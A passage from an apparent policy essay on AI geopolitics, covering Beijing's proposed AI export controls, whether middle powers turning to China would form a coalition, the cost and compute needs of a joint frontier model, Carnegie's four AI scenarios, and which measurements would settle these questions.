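Beijing may also limit access. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final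 list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under these rules, a foreign ministry could most easily use a restricted model on servers in China, but Beijing could cut off that access. The Chinese developer might need a licence to install the model in the ministry's own data centre, where access would be more secure. Beijing could not recall copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could delay or block the release of the next version. If open models stopped improving for a year while closed ones kept their present pace, the tasks closed models can handle would go from 1.74 times to nearly eight times as long as those open models can handle.

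The US government could also make open models harder to use. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Whether turning to China would be a coalition

A government that downloads a Chinese model is hedging, because it promises Beijing nothing and can stop using the model at any time. If it also rents Chinese cloud services, buys Huawei chips and stores its data in Chinese systems, it has a second supplier that can coerce it.

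Waltz might still call this balancing, because China is the weaker of the two AI powers. But if twenty countries each signed their own agreement with Beijing, each would be a customer with little say over how China used its growing strength. They might limit American power without gaining much independence. They would have a coalition of their own only if they bargained with China together and could refuse its terms.

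Relying on China would also divide the coalition's likely members. Japan, India and Vietnam have territorial disputes with China, whereas Brazil has none and might accept more Chinese technology. The coalition would therefore probably lose several of the countries with the most to contribute.

These problems may matter less if a turn to China is only a threat. Davidson suggests such a threat in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*. The Dutch historian Arend Jan Boekestijn proposes a European version in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (2026). He would stop sales of ASML machines to the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced American models, and would talk to China if that failed. For the threat to work, Washington would have to believe that Europe would rather depend on China than stay in its present position, which is hard to believe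 while Europe needs American help against Russia.

### What a joint frontier model would take

Besides chips, staff and political support, Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years includes $25 billion to buy about half of the middle powers' existing AI industry, another $25 billion mainly to rent computing power while data centres are being built, and $13 billion for energy and grid improvements.

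Funding is the easiest part of the project. At $125 billion a year, it would cost the European Union, Canada and Australia about 0.5 percent of their combined national income. The biggest American technology companies are spending more than five times as much on computing clusters this year, but they also have to serve huge numbers of customers, which the project would not have to do at first.

Computing power is much scarcer. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) measures AI computing power in October 2025 in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, and counts 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined. Leicht's three million newer chips would equal roughly 7.5 million H100s, or 95 times what those six had. The count probably misses many clusters, so the true multiple is lower. But even if the six had ten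 times the counted amount, the project would need more than nine times their total.

The data centres would also need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Leicht would spread them among countries with spare electricity, such as France, Finland and Australia. American companies want sites and power in many of the same places, so a host government would have to turn down investors ready to pay immediately.

Leicht envisages a team of seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff. Those hired away from American developers would bring knowledge of those companies' methods. His figures are rough. For example, he allows $10 billion to pay the senior researchers for four years, but at $8 million a year each they would cost less than $5 billion, though the difference hardly changes the total. He also thinks the opportunity to gain knowledge this way is shrinking, because American developers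 increasingly keep their teams' work separate, so each person hired away knows less.

Coding agents now do much of the work inside an AI developer, and the best ones are American. Leicht expects access to them to be the hardest part of staffing the project. If a Chinese open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro or a successor, can do much of the coding, Washington could slow the project by withholding American agents, but not stop it. American developers would still have better agents, including some they had not released.

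No comparable substitute exists for American chips. Leicht points out that Washington might even sell chips to China while refusing them to allies, because it fears that refusing China would push it to develop its own. Allies may be less able to develop their own chips, and so may have less leverage over Washington. A coalition could buy chips before announcing its purpose, but an order for three million would be difficult to hide.

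A cheaper option is a shared open model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends this to keep the market for models competitive. Chinese developers already release free models that serve much the same purpose, so the main benefit would be protection in case Beijing stopped those releases. That could still be worth paying for, but such a model would not match the best American systems in a serious confrontation.

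### Speed and the frontier premium

A counter-coalition's prospects would differ greatly across the four scenarios that Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues describe. They sort the scenarios by how fast frontier AI improves and by the "frontier premium", which is how far the best systems surpass cheaper ones such as open models. Fast progress with a large gap is Chokepoint World, and fast progress with a small gap is Transform or Die. Slow progress with a small gap is Adopt for Advantage, and slow progress with a large gap is presumably Tiered Access.

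| Scenario | Withholding supplies | Chinese open-weight models | Joint frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Most valuable, but only if it hurts within months | Too weak for the most important work | Most needed and hardest to build |
| Tiered Access | Even a slow embargo has time to work | Good enough for routine services | Most feasible, because the frontier moves slowly |
| Transform or Die | Useful for securing chips | Strong while new releases continue | Hard to justify except as insurance |
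| Adopt for Advantage | Seldom needed | Good enough for nearly everything | Poor value |

In Chokepoint World, American developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and a reason to restrict its best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position in the supply chain is worth most to a middle power in this world. But a Dutch embargo that took a year or more to slow American growth might come too late, and the countries that could act faster, Taiwan and South Korea, need American protection. A joint project might also come too late, since Leicht expects it to need about two years to reach the frontier even if all goes well.

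Tiered Access would suit a coalition best. Members would want better AI than they could download, and they would have time to build data centres, hire staff and survive a dispute over chips. They might also feel less urgency, which would make it harder to raise $500 billion.

Late 2026 looks closest to the Transform or Die scenario, at least for public models, because progress is fast and the best open-weight model is only about 93 days behind. Faster progress could change that even if the lag stayed the same. With task length doubling every 5.5 months, a 93-day lead lets closed models handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open ones can. If task length doubled every six weeks, the same lead would raise that to about 4.6 times. Winter-Levy and colleagues likewise caution that speed and the premium are not fully independent, and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

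### What measurements would settle it

The most informative figure would be the gap between American developers' best internal models and the best model a dependent state could run on its own chips. Evaluators should measure it on work that matters to the state, such as defending a power grid, and report it both in days and as a difference in what the models can do. If downloaded models could complete nearly all of that work, a coalition would not need a frontier model. If they fell further behind each year, it would need either its own frontier model or something to bargain with for access to American ones.

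For China, the figures to watch are Huawei's AI chip exports and the time Beijing takes to license new open-weight models under its final rules. Large exports would make China a real alternative to Nvidia, but they would also make buyers more dependent on China. If Beijing refused licenses or delayed them for long, the models other countries had already downloaded would be useful only for a time.

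A joint project's prospects depend on how many chips its members own, could use together for a single training run, and could keep running without American help. Contracts for a million chips, backed by money that no member could withdraw, would be much better evidence than a declaration signed by twenty governments.

For the supply chain, analysts would need to compare how long American AI companies could keep expanding without Dutch machines, Taiwanese manufacturing or Korean memory with how long ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers could keep working without American parts and engineers. Both estimates would require confidential data on inventories and spare parts. If Korean factories would stop after three months and American companies had six months of memory, South Korea would give way first. If the figures were reversed, Washington would have to rely on threats about tariffs or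 troops.
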